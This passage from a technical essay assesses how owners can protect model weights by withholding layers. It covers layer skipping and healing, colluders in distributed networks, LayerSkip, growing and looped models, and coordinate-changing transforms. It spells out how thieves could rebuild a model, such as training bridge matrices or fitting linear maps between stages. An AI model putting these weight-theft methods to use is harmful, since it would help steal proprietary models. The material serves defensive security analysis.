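Sun, Pickett and colleagues did find one case in which percentages carried over well between model sizes. When they skipped the middle layers of Llama2-7B, 13B and 70B without healing, performance fell along similar curves as the share of skipped layers grew. An owner could use the curve from a small model to choose where to begin testing a larger one from the same family.

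The number of layers to withhold from one model is a poor guide to the number for another. MMLU accuracy fell to chance with 20% of the layers missing in the first Qwen models and around half missing in Llama-2, so withholding two of ten deep stages might be enough for those Qwen models, while Llama-2 might need five. Models in the same family can also differ, as Qwen3-32B shows.

The two thinned models from the offsite-tuning study differ even more. GPT2-XL lost 58% of its layers, and after distillation and tuning it scored 35.8% on HellaSwag, against 41.6% for the full model with the same tuned layers. OPT-6.7B lost only 31%, but Xiao and colleagues lacked the resources to distil it, and after tuning it scored 27.9% against 52.1%. OPT-6.7B did much worse despite losing a smaller share of its layers, probably in large part because its remaining middle layers hadn't been distilled. The share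 of layers removed is therefore of little use for predicting performance unless we also know whether the model was distilled afterwards.

How many layers to withhold also depends on the bar set by the best free model. Suppose that model scores 50, and two equally redundant models each keep 85% of their score when a holder repairs them after losing three stages. If the intact models score 80 and 55, the repaired ones score 68 and 47, so only the first is still worth stealing. The further a model is ahead of the free ones, the more of it the owner has to withhold. The amount also changes over time, because better free models raise the bar, which helps the owner, while cheaper computing lets the holder afford more repair.

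### Machines that pool their stages

If ten strangers each run one stage of a model, each lacks 90% of it. But several may collude, or one person may control several accounts. An owner who withholds layers can choose which ones are missing. In a network of strangers, the missing layers depend on which stages the colluders run, so the owner has to plan for the combination that would help them most.

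A ten-stage split meant to withstand seven colluders has to be safe for all 120 combinations of three missing stages, and evidence from Llama-2-70B suggests it wouldn't be. Seven participants who lacked only stages 7, 8 and 9 could connect stage 6 to stage 10, heal the result, and probably have a model with most of the original's MMLU score. Five participants who lacked stages 5 to 9 would have a model that scored near chance after light healing. Judged by MMLU, such a network might withstand five colluders but not seven, and fewer than five if they had a large training budget.

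The owner can regain some control by running stage 1 on a trusted machine. Colluders then lack the first eight layers, however many of them join. But all traffic has to pass through the owner's machine, which may become a bottleneck.

Copies of stages make collusion easier. A large network runs each stage on many machines, for speed and in case some fail. Suppose someone controls a tenth of all the machines, the network assigns machines to stages at random, and each stage has r copies. The chance that this person holds a given stage is

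1 − 0.9^r

With ten copies of each stage, they have a 65% chance of holding any given stage, so they can expect to hold six or seven of the ten. With twenty copies, the chance rises to 88%, and they have about a 27% chance of holding the entire model. They get another chance to obtain the missing stages each time the network reassigns machines. Limiting how many accounts one person can open would help, as would keeping each machine on the same stage permanently.

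Colluders also have better information than a thief with the same files, because they can use the machines on either side of a missing stage to record its real inputs and outputs, then train a replacement on them. They may be able to send their own text through the complete model too. The owner of such a network should run the attacks with as many of those recordings as colluders could collect before anyone noticed.

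## Changing the model so that a partial copy is worth less

Withholding more layers isn't always practical, because protected hardware is slow, and when strangers each run part of the model, the layers missing from a stolen copy depend on who colludes. An owner can instead change the model so that losing the same layers harms the copy more. The owner can try this during training, with methods that leave fewer redundant layers, or afterwards, by rewriting the weights so that the layers on either side of a gap no longer work together.

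### Making deep layers do more

Deep layers are redundant partly because the residual stream grows as layers add to it, so late additions count for less. To slow this growth, Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm scaling, which divides the rescaled input of layer l by √l:

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(Norm(x(l)) / √l)

Layer 4 gets its input at half strength and layer 64 at one-eighth. The method adds no parameters and has no settings to tune. In a model with 130 million parameters, the variance of the last layer's output reached 175 with ordinary pre-norm and about 25 with the scaling.

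The scaled models also predicted text better. Sun and colleagues report that perplexity fell from 17.02 to 15.71 in a model with a billion parameters. With 7 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50.

An owner cares more about what happens when layers are missing. In the 130-million-parameter model, deleting a deep layer lowered accuracy more with LayerNorm scaling than without it, and the drop varied less with depth. This is the only direct evidence that the scaling makes missing layers more damaging, and it comes from deleting single layers of a tiny model. Sun and colleagues also report angular distances above 0.6 between most neighbouring layers. Taken literally, that means most layers turn the residual stream by more than 108 degrees, so they may have rescaled the figure.

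It isn't obvious why the scaling should make deep layers matter more. In the earlier simple case, every layer adds a vector of length 1 in a random direction. If shrinking a layer's input shrinks its output equally, the scaling reduces the squared length of the stream after 64 layers from 64 to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/64, or about 4.7. But it also reduces the length of the vector that layer 65 adds to 0.12, so that layer turns the stream by about 3 degrees instead of 7. Any benefit therefore has to come from what the deep layers learn during training, as Sun and colleagues argue it does.

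An independent test, *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025), didn't find that benefit. It used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 200 and 400 billion tokens, far more than Sun and colleagues used. By its measures, the models with LayerNorm scaling relied on their late layers slightly less than ordinary models did. The longer training may explain the disagreement, or the original effect may be limited to very small models.

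Depth may also be a problem for LayerNorm scaling. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that models with the scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, even at their best learning rate. *IMU-1* (2026), which describes a small language model trained with the scaling, suggests that it could help more in deeper models, though.

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) links sparsity to better use of layers. A model is sparse when many of its activations, attention weights or parameters are at or near zero, and weight decay is one source of sparsity. The evidence is an association in the paper's own training runs.

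Researchers designed all of these methods to get more out of training compute, not to keep a model secret, and no one in these studies tried to repair a scaled model after removing layers. An interested owner could train two small models, one with the scaling and one without, and run the skipping and healing tests on both.

### Growing a model from copies of its own layers

Kapl and colleagues got clearer results by growing models. They began with four layers, trained them for a while, copied four layers from the middle and inserted the copies there. They repeated this until the model had 24 layers. Each copy starts identical to its original and diverges from it with further training. An existing method, MIDAS, copies the middle block of four, while their variant, LIDAS, copies the four layers around the exact middle.

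| 1.7-billion-parameter model | Loss on new text | Maths word problems | Synthetic reasoning tasks | Where accuracy on one reasoning task stops rising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 1.96 | 13.75 | 34.84 | Layer 18 |
| LayerNorm scaling | 1.97 | 11.0 | 44.38 | Before layer 18 |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.07 | 40.88 | The last layer |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.59 | 47.34 | The last layer |

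The last column shows predictions read from each layer through a small linear adapter, trained to map the layer's output to the form that the final output matrix expects. An attacker who had the bottom of the model and the output matrix, but none of the layers between, could do something similar. With the ordinary model, that attacker could be missing the last six layers and lose almost no accuracy on the task, whereas with a grown model every missing layer would lower accuracy somewhat. Growing the model also made training 1.29 times as fast.

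However, a grown model is probably easier to repair with substitutes, because its middle blocks do similar work. Kapl and colleagues swapped neighbouring blocks of four layers in grown models with a fairly small loss in performance. Swapping middle blocks of eight layers reduced the ordinary model to guessing, but not the grown models. The feed-forward weights of a grown model's blocks also resemble one another, while those of the ordinary model's blocks have almost nothing in common.

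Averaging two layers usually fails when their internal units are in different orders. Blocks that began as copies should have their units in much the same order, so someone holding part of the model could fill a four-layer gap with the block next to it, or with an average of the blocks on both sides. Nobody has tested this. An owner who grows a model by copying blocks should test both repairs first, because a good score with the gap left empty is weak evidence of how well either would work.

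### Training that makes gaps harmless

Some developers want a model that still works with some layers removed, because removing layers makes it faster. *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019) introduced LayerDrop, which switches off whole layers at random during training. This trains the remaining layers to work without the missing ones, so the developer can later delete layers to get a smaller model.

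Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, extended the idea to Llama models. In each training step, every layer has some chance of being off:

x(l+1) = x(l) + M · f(x(l))

M is 0 with probability p(l) and 1 otherwise. The probability rises with depth:

p(l) = p_max · (2^(l/(L−1)) − 1)

The layers are numbered from 0 to L − 1. In a 32-layer model with p_max set to 20%, the first layer is always on, layer 16 is off about 9% of the time and the last layer is off 20% of the time. Elhoushi and colleagues also raise these rates gradually over the run when they train a model from scratch.

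*LayerSkip* also trains earlier layers to predict tokens. Normally, only the last layer learns to produce vectors that the output matrix can convert into token predictions. *LayerSkip* applies the output matrix after earlier layers as well, and includes the errors of those early predictions in the training loss. The finished model can then stop at an early layer and still predict a token. It generates text by drafting several tokens with its early layers and then using the later layers to check those tokens together, which made generation 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast, depending on the task.

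This training is close to the worst preparation for secrecy. Someone who has the first half of the layers and the output matrix has a small model that the owner trained to work alone. Withholding the deep layers would protect little more than the difference in quality between that small model and the full one.

Withholding the first layers should work at least as well as before. *LayerSkip* never drops the first layer during training, and Elhoushi and colleagues want the model to rely more on its early layers. LayerDrop doesn't favour early layers, so it may make withholding the first layers less effective too. *LayerSkip* can also be applied in a later fine-tuning run, so an owner who adopts it for speed after choosing which layers to withhold has to repeat the tests.

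### Models that reuse the same layers

A looped transformer runs one block of layers many times, feeding the output of each pass into the next. More passes add computation per token without adding weights. Kapl and colleagues cite the recurrent-depth model that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues presented in 2025 as an example, and say it is meant to let a model refine its answer over repeated passes.

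When a model reuses layers, the share of layers it computes with a set of weights can differ from the share of weights it stores in that set. Suppose a model has two ordinary layers at the bottom, a shared block of four that runs 20 times, and two ordinary layers at the top. It computes 84 layers but stores only eight. Anyone who gets the shared block, including a stranger who runs it as part of a network, has half the weights and can compute 80 of the 84 layers. They lack only the two layers at each end.

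Reuse could help if the owner can choose what to withhold. Withholding the shared block leaves the holder with four of the 84 layers, and withholding just one layer of the block leaves 20 gaps, one in each pass. But the holder has to train only one replacement block, which means rebuilding far fewer weights than in an ordinary 84-layer model, and all 20 passes provide a training signal. How these effects balance is an open question, and pruning results for ordinary transformers can't answer it.

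### Changing coordinates at every boundary

Long and colleagues protect a model in a very different way, by changing how its weights are represented without changing what it computes. They designed their method, Unextractable Protocol Models (NeurIPS 2025), for the networks of strangers described earlier.

In such a network, someone with a few machines can leave and rejoin under new names until they have collected every stage. Suppose they control one machine in a thousand, the model has ten stages with ten copies of each, and the network assigns machines at random at each step. After 1,000 steps, they have almost certainly collected all ten stages. If the model has finished training, stages collected at different times still work together.

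To prevent this, the network regularly picks a random invertible matrix T for each boundary between stages. The stage before the boundary multiplies its last weight matrix by T, and the stage after it multiplies its first weight matrix by the inverse, T⁻¹. The two cancel:

x · T · T⁻¹ · U = x · U

Here x is the row vector that would have crossed the boundary, and U is the next stage's first matrix. Both machines then delete T.

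In a two-number example, the first stage outputs (3, 4), and the matrices are as follows.

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U, the next stage's original matrix | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| T, the first transform | 0.6, 0.8 | −0.8, 0.6 |
| T⁻¹ · U, the next stage's matrix after one round | 1.2, −0.8 | 1.6, 0.6 |
| S, the second transform | 0, 1 | −1, 0 |
| S⁻¹ · T⁻¹ · U, the next stage's matrix after two rounds | −1.6, −0.6 | 1.2, −0.8 |

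Before any transform, the next stage computes (3, 4) · U = (6, 4). After the first round, the first stage outputs (−1.4, 4.8), and the next stage's new matrix turns this into (6, 4) again. After the second round, the first stage outputs (−4.8, −1.4), and the result is still (6, 4). But someone who took the first stage after round one and the next stage after round two would feed (−1.4, 4.8) into the second-round matrix and get (8, −3) instead of (6, 4).

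To fix the mismatch, the thief needs the product of all the transforms between the two thefts, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix. In this example, S is the bridge matrix. Participants see the transforms at their own boundaries, so they could bridge one round. The network therefore makes anyone who joins wait two rounds.

A transformer needs one more matrix, because the residual stream carries x past each layer unchanged and would otherwise stay in the old coordinates. A stage that computed x + f(x) now computes x · Q + f(x), where

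Q = A⁻¹ · B

A is the product of all the transforms so far at the stage's entrance, and B is the product at its exit. Each boundary has its own transforms, so A and B differ. Q depends on both, so a stage fits its neighbours only if all three come from nearly the same time. A thief therefore has to collect every stage within three consecutive rounds. In the example with one machine in a thousand, the chance of doing this at some point in 1,000 rounds is below one in a trillion.

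The protection weakens quickly as the thief's share of the machines grows. If the model has ten stages with ten copies of each, and assignments are random each round, someone who controls a tenth of the machines has about a 65% chance of holding every stage at least once in any three rounds. The transforms also don't protect stages that colluders hold at the same time, because those stages are designed to work together.

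### What the transforms cost

Long and colleagues measured the overhead on Llama 3.2 1B, with new transforms every 30 seconds. Running the model took about 3% longer, used 0.1% more bandwidth and needed 10% more graphics memory, mostly for the extra matrices. One transform takes 0.05 seconds, which is far less than 3% of 30 seconds, so the latency figure presumably counts the transforms at every layer. The researchers simulated the network on one machine, so the overhead could differ on a real network.

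Repeated multiplication also builds up rounding errors. In 32-bit precision, 10,000 rounds changed perplexity by less than 0.01, but in the 16-bit formats that most models use, the errors eventually ruined the model. Keeping a high-precision copy of the weights on disk and applying each transform to that copy solved the problem.

Applying a transform every 100 steps added 1.6% to training time and under 1% to memory use. Random rotations, which leave the lengths of vectors unchanged, worked best. With them, three sizes of GPT-2 reached almost the same loss as without transforms. The method doesn't work with Adam, a very common training algorithm, because Adam stores the squares of gradients, which lack the signs that the transform needs. Long and colleagues used a newer algorithm, Muon, instead.

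They also acknowledge a drawback for everyone else. If nobody can assemble the weights, nobody can inspect them for dangerous behaviour or switch the model off.

### Fine-tuning pieces that don't fit

A thief with a full set of mismatched stages can still fine-tune them, at 60% or more of the cost of training from scratch. Long and colleagues tested this with two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Meta's original and one they had trained themselves. They treated each layer as a stage and put a mismatch at every boundary. Before fine-tuning, the stitched models had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights.

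The 60% figure is for reaching a perplexity of 20. Reaching 17, which is close to the best a model of this size can do on a sensible training budget, took about 80%. So the stolen weights saved the thief some work, but less when the thief wanted a better model.

This falls short of the requirement that Long and colleagues set in 2024. They argue that even a tenth of the training cost would be too much for any individual or small group, which is probably true for a frontier model but not for a small one.

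The 60% is also only an upper limit on what a clever thief would need. The attack adjusted all the weights in the ordinary way. But the stolen weights are still correct apart from an unknown change of coordinates at each boundary, so a thief could freeze them and train only one square matrix per boundary, which leaves far fewer numbers to find. Long and colleagues didn't test this attack, and an owner should test it before relying on the 60%.

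A more direct attack uses the vectors that pass between stages. If the same input crossed a boundary before and after several rounds, the thief could calculate the bridge matrix by solving linear equations, but the inputs normally differ. A participant could force a match by sending the same fake vectors both times, but the network can detect this by comparing each machine's outputs with those of other copies of the stage.

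### Skipping a stage when the coordinates differ

The transforms also prevent a group from skipping a missing stage. Suppose a group holds stages 1 to 3 and 5 to 10 from the same moment but lacks stage 4. In an ordinary model, they could connect stage 3 directly to stage 5. In the transformed model, stage 3 outputs vectors in one set of coordinates, and stage 5 is built to take them in another. In thousands of dimensions, a random rotation leaves a vector almost at right angles to the original, so stage 5 receives what amounts to noise. Filling the gap by copying or averaging layers from either side fails for the same reason.

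To skip the missing stage, the group needs the matrix that converts one set of coordinates to the other. That matrix is Q, on the missing stage's own skip path, and the group doesn't have it. Long and colleagues never tested this case. They mention a thief with a large subset of the stages only when discussing networks without transforms, and all their stitching experiments used complete sets of stages.

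The obstacle therefore looks strong against a thief who simply joins the ends, but no one knows how well it would hold up against one who trains the missing matrix. For a 70-billion-parameter model whose vectors are 8,192 numbers long, that matrix has about 67 million entries, roughly a hundredth of the 7 billion or so weights in the missing stage of eight layers. A thief could freeze everything else and train the matrix on ordinary text. A single mismatch may also be much easier to repair than one at every layer. Long and colleagues found that the best learning rate was close to that of ordinary fine-tuning when there were only a few mismatches, and closer to that of training from scratch when there were many. They don't report how much less compute the repair took with fewer mismatches.

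The obstacle mostly disappears if colluders run the machines on both sides of the missing stage and see the same tokens pass through. They can then fit a linear map from the vectors entering the missing stage to the vectors leaving it. Fitting the map takes roughly as many tokens as each vector has numbers. Llama 3.2 1B has vectors of 2,048 numbers, and each batch in the overhead test had 4,096 tokens, so one batch might be enough. The map would convert the coordinates and imitate part of what the missing stage did, much like the linear repairs that Su and colleagues used on pruned models. Checking for fake vectors wouldn't help, because the vectors the colluders use are genuine.

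### Using one transform in a fixed split

An owner who hands out a partial copy only once can use the same idea without a network. If layers 11 to 14 are withheld, the owner rotates the coordinates of everything above the gap and builds the conversion into the withheld layers. The complete model works as before, but the exposed layers above the gap no longer use the same coordinates as those below it. This is worth doing in most cases because it takes only a few matrix multiplications and no training. The owner should still assume that the holder will find the rotation, and choose which layers to withhold as if it weren't there.

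The rotation adds less protection when the secret layers are the first ones. A holder who skips from the embedding table to layer 3 will still face the mismatch, but one who trains new first layers won't, because new layers can learn to produce output in any coordinates.

Rotating the weights also adds almost no protection if the owner fine-tuned a public model. The exposed weights are then close to a rotated version of weights that anyone can download, and whoever holds the partial copy can find the rotation by comparing the two.
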